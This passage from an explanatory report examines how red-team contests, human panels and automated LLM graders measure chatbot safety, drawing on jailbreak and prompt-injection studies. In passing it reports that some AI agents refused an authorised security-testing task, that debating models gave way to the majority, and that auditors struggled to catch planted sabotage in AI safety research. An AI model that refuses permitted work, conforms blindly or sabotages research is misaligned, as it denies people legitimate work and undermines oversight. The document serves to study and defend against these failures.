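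Hard tasks separate attackers much better than easy ones. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Of the 217 players who solved at least one, 98% solved the introductory challenge and 34% solved the last. Its figures imply that 123 players solved all of the first ten challenges, and 59% of these also solved the last one, compared with only two of the other 94 players. The first challenge would therefore be nearly useless for selecting attackers, and even a perfect record on the first ten does not reliably predict success on the last. These percentages overstate how well entrants did overall, because they exclude another 287 people who registered but solved nothing.

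A later contest suggests another reason to value success against hard targets. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from a US government centre for AI standards, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, but some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Someone who breaks a robust model once may therefore have learned more than someone who breaks a weak one many times. Lin and colleagues also gave more points for difficult and serious flaws, so a professional with 8 findings outscored one with 13.

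A very difficult target can hide the differences between attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype safeguard that Anthropic had built to stop a model from giving out information about weapons of mass destruction. They invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a method of extracting answers to all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody obtained more than six at roughly full detail.

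If the researchers had recorded only complete success, every attacker would have scored zero, even the one who came closest. Counting partial answers showed that the safeguard leaked some information. One report initially appeared to show complete success, but the attack depended on a fault in how the researchers had deployed the safeguard. The fault still mattered because a real attacker could exploit a flaw in either the safeguard or its deployment. The prototype also refused many more requests than later versions did, so its results may not apply to them.

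Experts often fail even against weaker targets. In *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), seven experienced red teamers spent 144 hours attacking AI agents that handled simulated banking tasks. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386, or 13%, worked on at least one model. The total cost was about $20,000, or roughly $52 per successful strategy. The 13% isn't comparable with the 3.4% in Gray Swan's contest, because a strategy here had several chances to succeed, against different models and in two formats.

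### Disagreement over whether an attack worked

All these counts depend on someone grading whether each attack succeeded, and graders disagree about this, as physicians do in their own judgments. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks and rate, from 0 to 4, how far each had succeeded in making the model say something bad. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.32. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to 0.55.

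The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of harm. The raters may also have lacked the knowledge to judge some attacks. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that someone without training in chemistry can't easily tell whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous substance would work. A convincing but useless answer could therefore count as a successful attack.

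Some disagreement among raters is related to their backgrounds. Weidinger and colleagues studied attempts to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about particular demographic groups. Raters who belonged to the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rules in 45% of conversations, compared with 30% for other raters. Neither rate can be checked against a verified answer, but members of a group may well recognise hostile language that others miss. Two raters judged each conversation and explained their ratings. When their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

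Newer studies with narrower questions report much better agreement. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts agreed on 93% of 700 jailbreak outcomes. The raters in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) decided whether each response gave meaningful help with a harmful request. They agreed on 89% of 300 items, with a kappa of 0.80. The researchers excluded the 34 unresolved items from their check of an automated grader. Excluding them is reasonable when no third rater is available, but it removes the cases on which a grader would probably do worst.

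*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also reports a kappa of 0.80, for two people who labelled a fifth of 600 jailbreak attempts. The researchers had balanced most of their sample between apparent successes and failures. As with the physicians who each flagged few answers, kappa would be lower if successes were rare. If only 3.4% of attempts truly succeeded, as in Gray Swan's contest, two raters who each erred independently on about 5% of items would have a kappa of only about 0.35, and about 60% of the successes each reported would be false. Real raters should do better, because many failed attacks end in an obvious refusal. Even so, an organiser can't assume agreement on a balanced sample will carry over to a contest where success is rare.

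The remaining disagreement tends to involve borderline responses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an automated grader judged each response five times, and a person then labeled some of the responses without seeing the verdicts. The person agreed with the grader on 79% of a small sample where all five verdicts were the same, but agreement was 56%, no better than chance, where the verdicts were split. Overall, the person counted 494 of 618 attacks as successful, compared with the grader's 402.

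A difference like that doesn't prove that either side is wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that two evaluators may define success differently, or may make different errors under the same definition. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of automated grader is an important source of variation in measured success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions whether such success rates support comparisons between systems at all. Comparisons between attackers need the same caution. If one tester's raters count vague advice as a success and another's require detailed instructions, the first tester will look better without having found more.

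### People and automated attackers

In the university network study, Lin and colleagues ran several AI agents alongside the ten professionals. The best agent, a version of their own system ARTEMIS, beat nine of the ten, scoring 95 against the top professional's 111. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, while a professional costs about $60. But only 9 of the best version's 11 reports were valid, compared with 6 of 11 for a second version and 69 of 71 for the professionals. The agents used models from 2025, so today's would probably do better, but the comparison shows why an organiser should include the cost of checking false reports.

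How an agent organised its work made a large difference. Two existing agents refused the task, even though ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without refusals. Others stopped early, one in under 20 minutes, whereas the professionals kept reporting flaws throughout their time. A poor result from one automated attacker may therefore reflect its design more than the target's security.

An automated attack can also be repeated easily, so its reliability can be measured. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four language models 100 times each against the same test computer, which had three deliberately vulnerable services. The table omits Claude Sonnet 4 because failures at the provider cut short 39 of its runs. A strategy here means the sequence of stages the model went through.

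| Model | Runs that broke all three services | Runs that broke none | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 21 | 69 |

Gemini succeeded completely most often and varied its strategy least. GPT-4o-mini used a different strategy in almost every run but often failed to finish. Gemini is the better choice for checking whether known weaknesses are still open. If runs are independent, two Gemini runs are enough for a 98% chance of at least one complete success, whereas GPT-4o-mini needs about five.

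Variety might be more useful for finding unknown flaws, but Erdem's study can't test this, because the target had only three services to break and every model broke each of them in some runs. Different strategies may be different routes to the same weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini's runs were also longer on average, 24 steps to Gemini's 16, and longer sequences are more likely to differ. These are small, older models, so the figures matter less than the distinction between variety and success rate. An organiser should count how many different flaws an automated attacker finds over many runs, as well as how often it succeeds.

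People and machines are generally hard to compare as attackers because large-scale human testing is expensive and people differ in skill, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The organiser often doesn't need to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues pooled the attacks of their seven experts with those of two automated methods, and counted a case as broken if any attack worked. On the banking tasks, the pooled attacks broke 98% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19% for GPT-5.5. A fixed set of seven attacks had broken under 2% of cases for either model. The fixed attacks covered a wider range of tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

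Combining people and machines also helps find faults in research. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that pooled audits caught more planted flaws than single ones, and that people and models caught different flaws (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

### What a failed attack proves

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its chatbot has one serious flaw. It hires the expert who finds 60% of flaws, and the expert finds nothing. The expert would miss such a flaw 40% of the time, so the chance that it exists falls from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or 29%. This result is useful evidence of safety, but not proof. If the expert never looks for that kind of flaw, the chance stays at 50%.

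Kaur (2026), who works at a security firm's research lab, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how much a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful answers, should change an organiser's mind. The example uses a standard set of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose the organiser thinks it equally likely that a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 or to 1 in 2,000. A model with the higher rate would give no harmful answers 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77% of the time. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. If the two possible rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower the chance of the higher rate to 7%. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that common failures have become rarer, but weak evidence about rare failures.

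A skilled attacker can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts if they usually break weak systems and usually fail against strong ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the organiser starts with even odds that a system is unsafe, one failure to break it lowers that chance to 10%. A second attacker breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. This attacker succeeds more often overall, but a failure lowers the chance only to 40%.

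To interpret an attacker's failure, the organiser thus needs to know both the attacker's record of successes and how the attacker fares against systems already known to be robust. The leaders of Gray Swan's contest may have broken nearly every model they faced, so one of them breaking a model would reveal little about how robust it was. The number of attempts people needed is more informative. Across all participants, the attack success rate ranged from 1.5% on the most robust model to 6.5% on the least robust.

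The calculation also assumes that the attacker tried as hard as a real adversary would. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, an expert who gives up after 90 attempts will miss it about 40% of the time. A single reproduced success proves that the system can fail, whoever found it. If the hospital's expert finds nothing, the report should state which topics the expert tried, for how long and with how many attempts, so that the next tester can search elsewhere.

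## Panels: ways of pooling, shared errors and lost minority views

An organiser can pool the flaws that several people find, but needs a rule for combining their verdicts when they grade the same answer and disagree. Suppose five physicians each score six of the hospital chatbot's answers for danger, from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counts as a vote for "dangerous".

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | Votes for "dangerous" | Mean | Median |
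|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5.4 | 4 |

### Five rules applied to the same scores

A majority vote needs only the verdicts. Because it does not account for how strongly anyone feels, it passes answer 6, which two physicians thought very dangerous.

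The mean reflects strength of opinion, and for answer 6 it is 5.4, which is above the cutoff. It works well only if the physicians all use the scale the same way, since one who uses the whole scale has more influence than one who stays near the middle. A single slip can also distort it. If C typed 10 instead of 0 for answer 4, the mean would rise from 1.6 to 3.6, while the median would stay at 2. With an odd number of judges and a fixed cutoff, the median always gives the same yes-or-no verdict as the majority, so answer 6 passes by the median too.

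Accuracy-weighted voting gives more influence to judges with better records, so the organiser needs verified answers from an earlier test. Suppose A and B were right 90% of the time on that test and the other three were right 70% of the time. If the physicians err independently, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right, which is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for A and B and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the others. On answer 6, the votes for "dangerous" from A and B total 4.39 and the other three votes total 2.54, so the panel calls the answer dangerous. The difference corresponds to an 86% chance of danger if dangerous and safe answers are equally common, but only 41% if one answer in ten is dangerous, so the organiser also needs a rough idea of how common dangerous answers are. If a cruder version used the accuracies themselves as weights, A and B would have 1.8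 against 2.1, and the panel would pass the answer.

Dawid-Skene estimation, which two statisticians published in 1979, works out the weights without verified answers. It needs a table in which the same judges have judged many of the same items. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Take the majority verdicts as provisional right answers.
2. Count how often each judge matches them. A and B match on five of the six answers, and C, D and E on four.
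3. Turn these rates into weights, ln(5/1) = 1.61 for A and B and ln(4/2) = 0.69 for the others, and vote again. A and B now win on answer 6, by 3.22 to 2.08.
4. Repeat until nothing changes. A and B now match all six provisional answers and the others only three each, so A and B decide everything.

The full method uses probabilities instead of firm verdicts and estimates each judge's missed dangers and false alarms separately. Both versions treat consistent agreement as a sign of accuracy. If A and B had trained together and shared misconceptions, the table could look the same, and the procedure would let those two judges decide the outcome even though they make the same mistakes.

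### Strict and lenient professionals

Majority voting also makes a panel's strictness more predictable. Suppose five physicians agree on how dangerous each answer is, but their thresholds for flagging an answer are danger levels of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The majority then flags every answer at level 5 or above. Replacing the strictest physician with one whose threshold is 1 leaves the panel's threshold at 5.

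Kurvers and colleagues measured this effect in 2021, using existing verdicts from radiologists, dermatologists and fingerprint examiners. They repeatedly drew two experts at random and compared the share of true cases that each detected. The gap averaged 13 percentage points for breast cancer, 13 for skin cancer and 17 for fingerprints. Between two random panels of five, the gap averaged 6, 6 and 10 points, reductions of 52%, 54% and 41% before rounding. Differences in how much evidence the experts required also shrank substantially in all three fields.

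However, average strictness barely changed. Pooling protects a patient from an unusually lenient doctor, but not when doctors as a whole are too lenient. Kurvers and colleagues warn that greater consistency could even increase trust in a majority that is wrong.

### What discussion does to the votes

The physicians could instead discuss the answers and give a joint verdict. This works best when members know different things. If A explains that answer 6 relies on a withdrawn guideline, C, D and E may change their minds, which no way of counting votes could achieve. But A and B may also give way only because the others outnumber them. Either way, the record will show five matching verdicts but not how the physicians reached them.

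Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven language models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct, and checked their verdicts against extensive tests of the code. The models first judged alone, then went through three rounds in which each saw the other six verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning behind them. On the 291 pieces of code with usable verdicts in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy rose by less than one point. By the third round the majority was wrong on 22 pieces of code, all unanimously, compared with 8 unanimous errors at the start. The models' errors had become almost identical, so seven verdicts gave hardly more information than one.

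Persuasion explains little of this. When models changed their verdicts, 96% of the changes were towards the majority they were shown. In another test, Shu showed them random verdicts with stock reasons, and 90% of the changes followed the random majority. Asking each model to reconsider, without telling it anything about the others, produced 80% of the rise in unanimity. An organiser should therefore record separate verdicts before any reconsideration or discussion.

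Split votes in the first round were a weak warning of error, since the majority was wrong on 9% of them and 7% of unanimous votes. Shu argues that discussion destroys a useful warning because 16 of the 24 first-round errors came with split votes. This overstates the loss, since about 60% of all first-round votes were split. Close votes were a better warning. Across all 600 pieces of code in the study, the majority was right on 65.3% of 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the rest. Shu left 309 of the 600 out of the main comparison because some model gave an unreadable verdict. Many of these had been close votes, so the effect of discussion on the hardest cases is still unclear.

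Other studies also give little reason to expect debate between models to improve verdicts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of one model debate whether evidence supported a claim. Depending on the data set, the panel ranged from 8.5 points more accurate than a single judge to 4.4 points less accurate. These figures don't isolate the effect of debate, because the single judge was a different variant of the model. However, the second round of arguments added little that was new. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that debating models quickly settled on a shared, biased decision, and that making their answers more random weakened both the consensus and the bias. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites research in which debate was no more accurate than independent answers combined by the same rule.

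### A jury of small models

The usual argument for panels of models comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, researchers commonly used GPT-4 alone as a judge. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three smaller models from different companies, which judged separately. They used the most common verdict for yes-or-no judgments and the mean for scores from 1 to 5. One task was to decide whether a model's answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The table gives each judge's kappa with human annotators on three sets of questions.

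| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost about one-eighth to one-seventh as much. But on Natural Questions, each small model on its own also beat GPT-4. The small models' average kappa was 0.736, so about four-fifths of the panel's advantage came from using different judges and one-fifth from pooling them. GPT-4 was also performing below its ability, since its kappa rose to 0.725 when Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink". On HotpotQA, an organiser who knew to pick Haiku would have done slightly better than with the panel.

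The panel had a clearer advantage in fairness. On one set of harder questions, every model that also served as a judge inflated its own mark more than any other judge did. On another set, Verga and colleagues measured how much a judge's error varied from model to model, since a judge can be too generous to some models and too harsh to others. The standard deviation was 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel. A hospital whose chatbot runs on one company's model therefore has good reason to include judges from other companies.

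### Nine models worth about two votes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label was the reference answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%.

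Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

Kohli also compared pooling rules, on this task and three others. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Task | Majority | Accuracy-weighted | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge |
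|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Weighting votes by accuracy could do little to change the panel's decisions. On the first task, the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. If the weights equal the accuracies, the four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the other five have 3.30, so the weights can break ties but never overturn a 5–4 vote. Dawid-Skene estimation could overturn majorities, and on the first task it made the panel worse, which is a known risk when errors are correlated.

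Kohli's "best single judge" is the one that scored highest on the same items, so an organiser would need the answers to identify it. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench. A judge picked at random from the nine would have an expected accuracy of 67.5% on the first task, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher. But the 6.5-point gap on SNLI is too large to be explained by luck, and a modest test with verified answers would probably have revealed it.

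The reference answers are another weakness, because they record what most people thought. On 51 pairs, none of the nine models gave the reference answer, and 36 of these were in the third of the data where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the same label as the panel, so some of the unanimous errors may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the nine models were worth only 1.99 votes on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

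Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three tasks with human labels, about twice as many as the models. But no ten people had labelled every item, so Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100. This method ignores any lasting habits that make particular people err together. The same 100 labels also determined the reference answers. All four tasks ask for a choice between two or three options, so the figures may not apply to grading a long medical answer.

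### Adding judges or changing them

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), a panel of 32 newer models judged 1,000 items from each of Kohli's first three tasks. Measured by right and wrong verdicts, the whole panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, so more than tripling the number of judges brought no improvement.

Li and colleagues show that the effective size depends on what the organiser wants from the panel. Suppose 60 of 100 physicians think an answer acceptable and 40 don't. A panel that votes unanimously for "acceptable" gives the majority's verdict but badly misrepresents how divided the profession is. The 32-model panel matched the human split of votes about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people would. Measured by how varied the models' departures from human opinion were, it was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. This last figure is the most flattering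 but the least useful to an overseer, because judges whose errors vary can still be wrong.

The choice of members mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. On all three tasks and on a set of online comments rated for toxicity, some replacement raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and variety by 25% to 56%. The models removed ranked 1st to 6th for individual accuracy but duplicated other strong models on the panel, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd.

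The accuracy gains may not hold on new items, because Li and colleagues chose the panels and tested them on the same items. They compared 3,645 candidate panels of five and 6,475 of seven. The smallest gain is one item in 1,000, and the best of thousands of panels could easily gain that much by luck. An organiser should repeat the comparison on new items before dropping a strong judge.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the most accurate judges shared their remaining errors most. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of three was still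 the most accurate, at 93.3%, so a panel with more independent votes can be less accurate if the extra members are weak enough. On 300 safety pairs, where the leading models had only a small advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%, though a difference that size could be chance.

Shared errors can also mislead an organiser who is comparing two chatbots. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of answers, the 1,000 votes are not separate observations, because the judges may share errors on the same pair. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

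A judge that isn't a language model may contribute more than another model would. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one of the majority's votes with the result of running some tests on the code. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. The tests were needed in only 16.2% of cases, because replacing one vote can only change decisions with a one-vote margin. The tests alone would have been 87.6% accurate.

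### The minority reading in a Thai bar examination

Some panels disagree because the grading rules are incomplete. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, held a mock Thai bar examination with three essay questions on commercial law. The candidates were 42 law students and practitioners, along with eight language models. The examiners didn't know that models had written any of the essays. Three examiners trained by the Bar Council and 26 language models then each scored the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. The language models received the same question, official grading rules, model answer and candidate's answer as the examiners.

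Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models the researchers studied most closely. Three answers to one question caused most of this gap. Without them, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. Each of the three answers reached the right conclusion about a company's obligations but failed to cite the section of the law that the reference answer relied on. The grading rules give 0 to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify how to treat a missing citation.

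| Disputed answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

All three examiners and the three closely studied models noticed the omission in the first answer, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. The mean of 5.3 falls in the range for "acceptable" reasoning, a category that no examiner chose. The median reflects only the majority's reading.

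The researchers sorted the 26 models by their average score on the three answers. They counted 22 as agreeing with B and C, three as in between and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, as closer to A. Even Nano agreed with A on only two answers and gave the other 5.5, so no model reproduced A's reading. One of the three in between, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave all 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its middling average hardly represents a compromise. The models' size, price and developer made no difference, and neither did their ability as candidates. The eight that also sat the examination scored between 8 and 20 out of 30, and none of them graded as A did.

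The figure of 22 somewhat overstates how many models sided with the majority, because any model averaging 5 or more was counted, and the three examiners' overall average was 5.1. But 16 of the 22 fell within the majority's range of 6 to 8. More seriously, the dispute over all three answers was about the same omission, so the study observed only one dispute among three people. A fourth examiner could have turned A's minority into a tie. The rules also don't settle whether A was right.

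Choosing graders by their agreement with the examiners would make A's reading even less likely to survive. Suppose one candidate grader scores the disputed answers exactly as A does and another exactly as B does. On average, the first is 3.7 points from the examiners' mean and the second is 1.6. A grader that gives all three answers a 5 is only 0.2 points away and would be chosen, although no examiner thought 5 was right. If the organiser uses the median as the target instead, the grader that matches B is chosen with a distance of zero, while the one that matches A is 5.3 points away. The researchers hadn't selected their 26 models in this way, so selection doesn't explain why the models converged. But such selection would remove any rare model that read the rules as A did, and the agreement figures for the remaining graders would look better as a result.

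### Correct dissent and divided responsibility

When a panel is wrong, at least one member often has the right answer. In Kohli's main test, the panel gave the wrong verdict on 280 sentence pairs, and at least one model had given the reference answer on 229 of them. An organiser who stores only the majority verdict loses those correct answers. But at least one model also dissented on 430 pairs where the majority was right, so dissent is a reason to recheck a verdict but isn't enough to reverse it.

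Deciding which dissenters to believe is hard. Shu describes an experiment from *Minority Sentinel* in which a language model read complete debates and could overrule the majority. Only 43% of its reversals were correct, and overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A deliberately cautious classifier, trained for the task, was correct in 81% of its reversals.

A human panel may also weaken each member's sense of responsibility. A physician who knows that four colleagues will read the same answer might read it less carefully, since no single member is responsible if the panel misses a danger. Kurvers and colleagues pooled verdicts that experts had given alone, so their results can't show this effect. Five independent physicians who each catch 80% of dangerous answers will catch 94% by majority vote. If sharing the work lowers each one's rate to 60%, the majority will catch only 68%, less than the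 80% that one physician working alone would catch. The hospital could check for this by slipping some answers with known dangers into the pile and recording who flagged each one.

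## Automated graders: why consistent does not mean correct

An automated grader can read all 1,000 of the hospital's answers, and it won't read less carefully because others are grading them too, as a panel member might. It applies a single standard to every answer, but running it again can't show whether that standard is right. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) illustrates this difference between reliability and validity with a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers would score the test alike, but it shows little about how well a pupil writes.

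### From rubric to score

Most automated graders are general-purpose language models with written instructions. A typical one works like this:

1. An expert writes a rubric, or a model turns an expert's solution into one.
2. A program sends the grader the task, the answer and one criterion, with instructions on how to judge.
3. The grader returns a verdict in a fixed format, often with a short explanation.
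4. The program combines the verdicts on all the criteria into a score.

An automated grader's results depend heavily on its instructions. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, includes the prompt it uses to grade simulated office work in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under this prompt, the grader must use only evidence in the submitted files and give no partial credit. It never sees the sources that a submission cites, so it must check only that the citations are present, specific and well formed. An invented citation in the proper format could therefore pass. A hospital that used this prompt might approve advice based on a guideline that doesn't exist.

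The prompt can also set how strict the grader is. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the researchers told GPT-5-mini to grade with extreme rigour and not to infer missing information. A milder instruction would probably have raised the scores.

The rule for combining verdicts into a score can change the result as much as the verdicts do. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had a model grade answers to 615 questions from business school cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% when answers earned partial credit for each criterion they met, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and these errors are independent, a perfect answer with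 13 criteria will count as incomplete 23% of the time.

A trained classifier learns what to count as dangerous from many labelled examples. It typically returns a number, such as a harm score between 0 and 1, and the organiser chooses the cutoff. The organiser can change a prompted grader's standard by editing the rubric, but can change a classifier's only by moving the cutoff or retraining it. The simplest graders only search for fixed phrases, such as the usual wording of a refusal, so they may mistake a refusal in other words for compliance.

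### One grader's strictness in every verdict

Suppose the hospital divides its answers among ten physicians, who score danger from 0 to 10. The average score across all physicians would be right, but a typical physician scores 1.5 points too high or too low. These differences add 1.5², or 2.25, to the mean squared error. An automated grader that scores every answer 1.5 points too low also adds 2.25.

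When two physicians score the same answers, their differences become visible, but a second run of the automated grader repeats its error. The physicians' errors are also noise that partly cancels across the 1,000 answers, so the overall average will typically be off by only about 0.5 points. Switching to one grader turns that noise into bias, which does not cancel, so the average will be off by the full 1.5 points.

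The bias can be very large. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven automated graders with teaching assistants who had marked 56 student projects. The marks here are out of 100.

| Grader | Average difference from the assistants | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 14.0 | 0.46 |
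| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 22.3 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 41.0 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |

GPT-6 Sol's average difference from the assistants' marks is the same size as its mean absolute error, so it marked essentially every project lower than they did. Opus 5.5 ranked the projects most like the assistants did, but it would be useless for applying their pass mark. Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants' average mark, partly because its overly high and overly low marks cancelled out, but it ranked the projects least like they did.

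The automated graders may have been this strict partly because they had no report of what happened when the code ran and used a slightly different rubric. The assistants may also have been generous. Still, a university that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6 Sol would see the average mark fall by 38 points even if the students' work stayed the same.

Adding 41 points to every mark from Opus 5.5 would correct its average but not its disagreements with the assistants over individual projects. The correlation between its marks and theirs is 0.74, so even the best straight-line adjustment would leave about 45% of the variation in the assistants' marks unexplained.

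### Reruns, rewording and new models

The easiest test of a grader's consistency is to rerun it on the same answers. Qwen 3 8B passed this test almost perfectly, even though it favoured answers in one position on the page. A harder test is to reword an answer without changing its substance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well automated graders recognise successful attacks, cites research in which an apologetic opening alone shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%.

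Changing the grader model can alter scores but leave rankings largely intact. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to score solutions to German law cases. Rescoring every solution with GPT-5.4-mini instead of GPT-5-mini did not change the paper's conclusions about the broad tiers of AI systems. Five other models then graded a subset. They differed in strictness, but their rankings of 12 AI systems correlated with the main grader's ranking at 0.92 to 0.97. The systems' average scores on the subset ranged from 38 to 69 out of 100, so much of this ranking was easy to reproduce. A hospital comparing two chatbots of similar quality could be less sure that another grader would rank them the same way.

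An organiser may not get to choose when the grader changes because, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out, companies often update or withdraw their models without notice. One defence is to record the exact version and keep the graded answers, so that a new grader can rescore them. Another is to keep using the old grader. Artificial Analysis still grades HealthBench with GPT-4.1, which is far behind today's best models. This keeps new results comparable with old ones, but it also preserves any mistakes GPT-4.1 makes.

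### Agreement with experts

Researchers usually validate a grader by comparing how often it agrees with experts to how often experts agree with each other. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this in *GDPval* for an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts compared pairs of finished work without labels showing who had made each piece, and a grader based on GPT-5 made the same comparisons.

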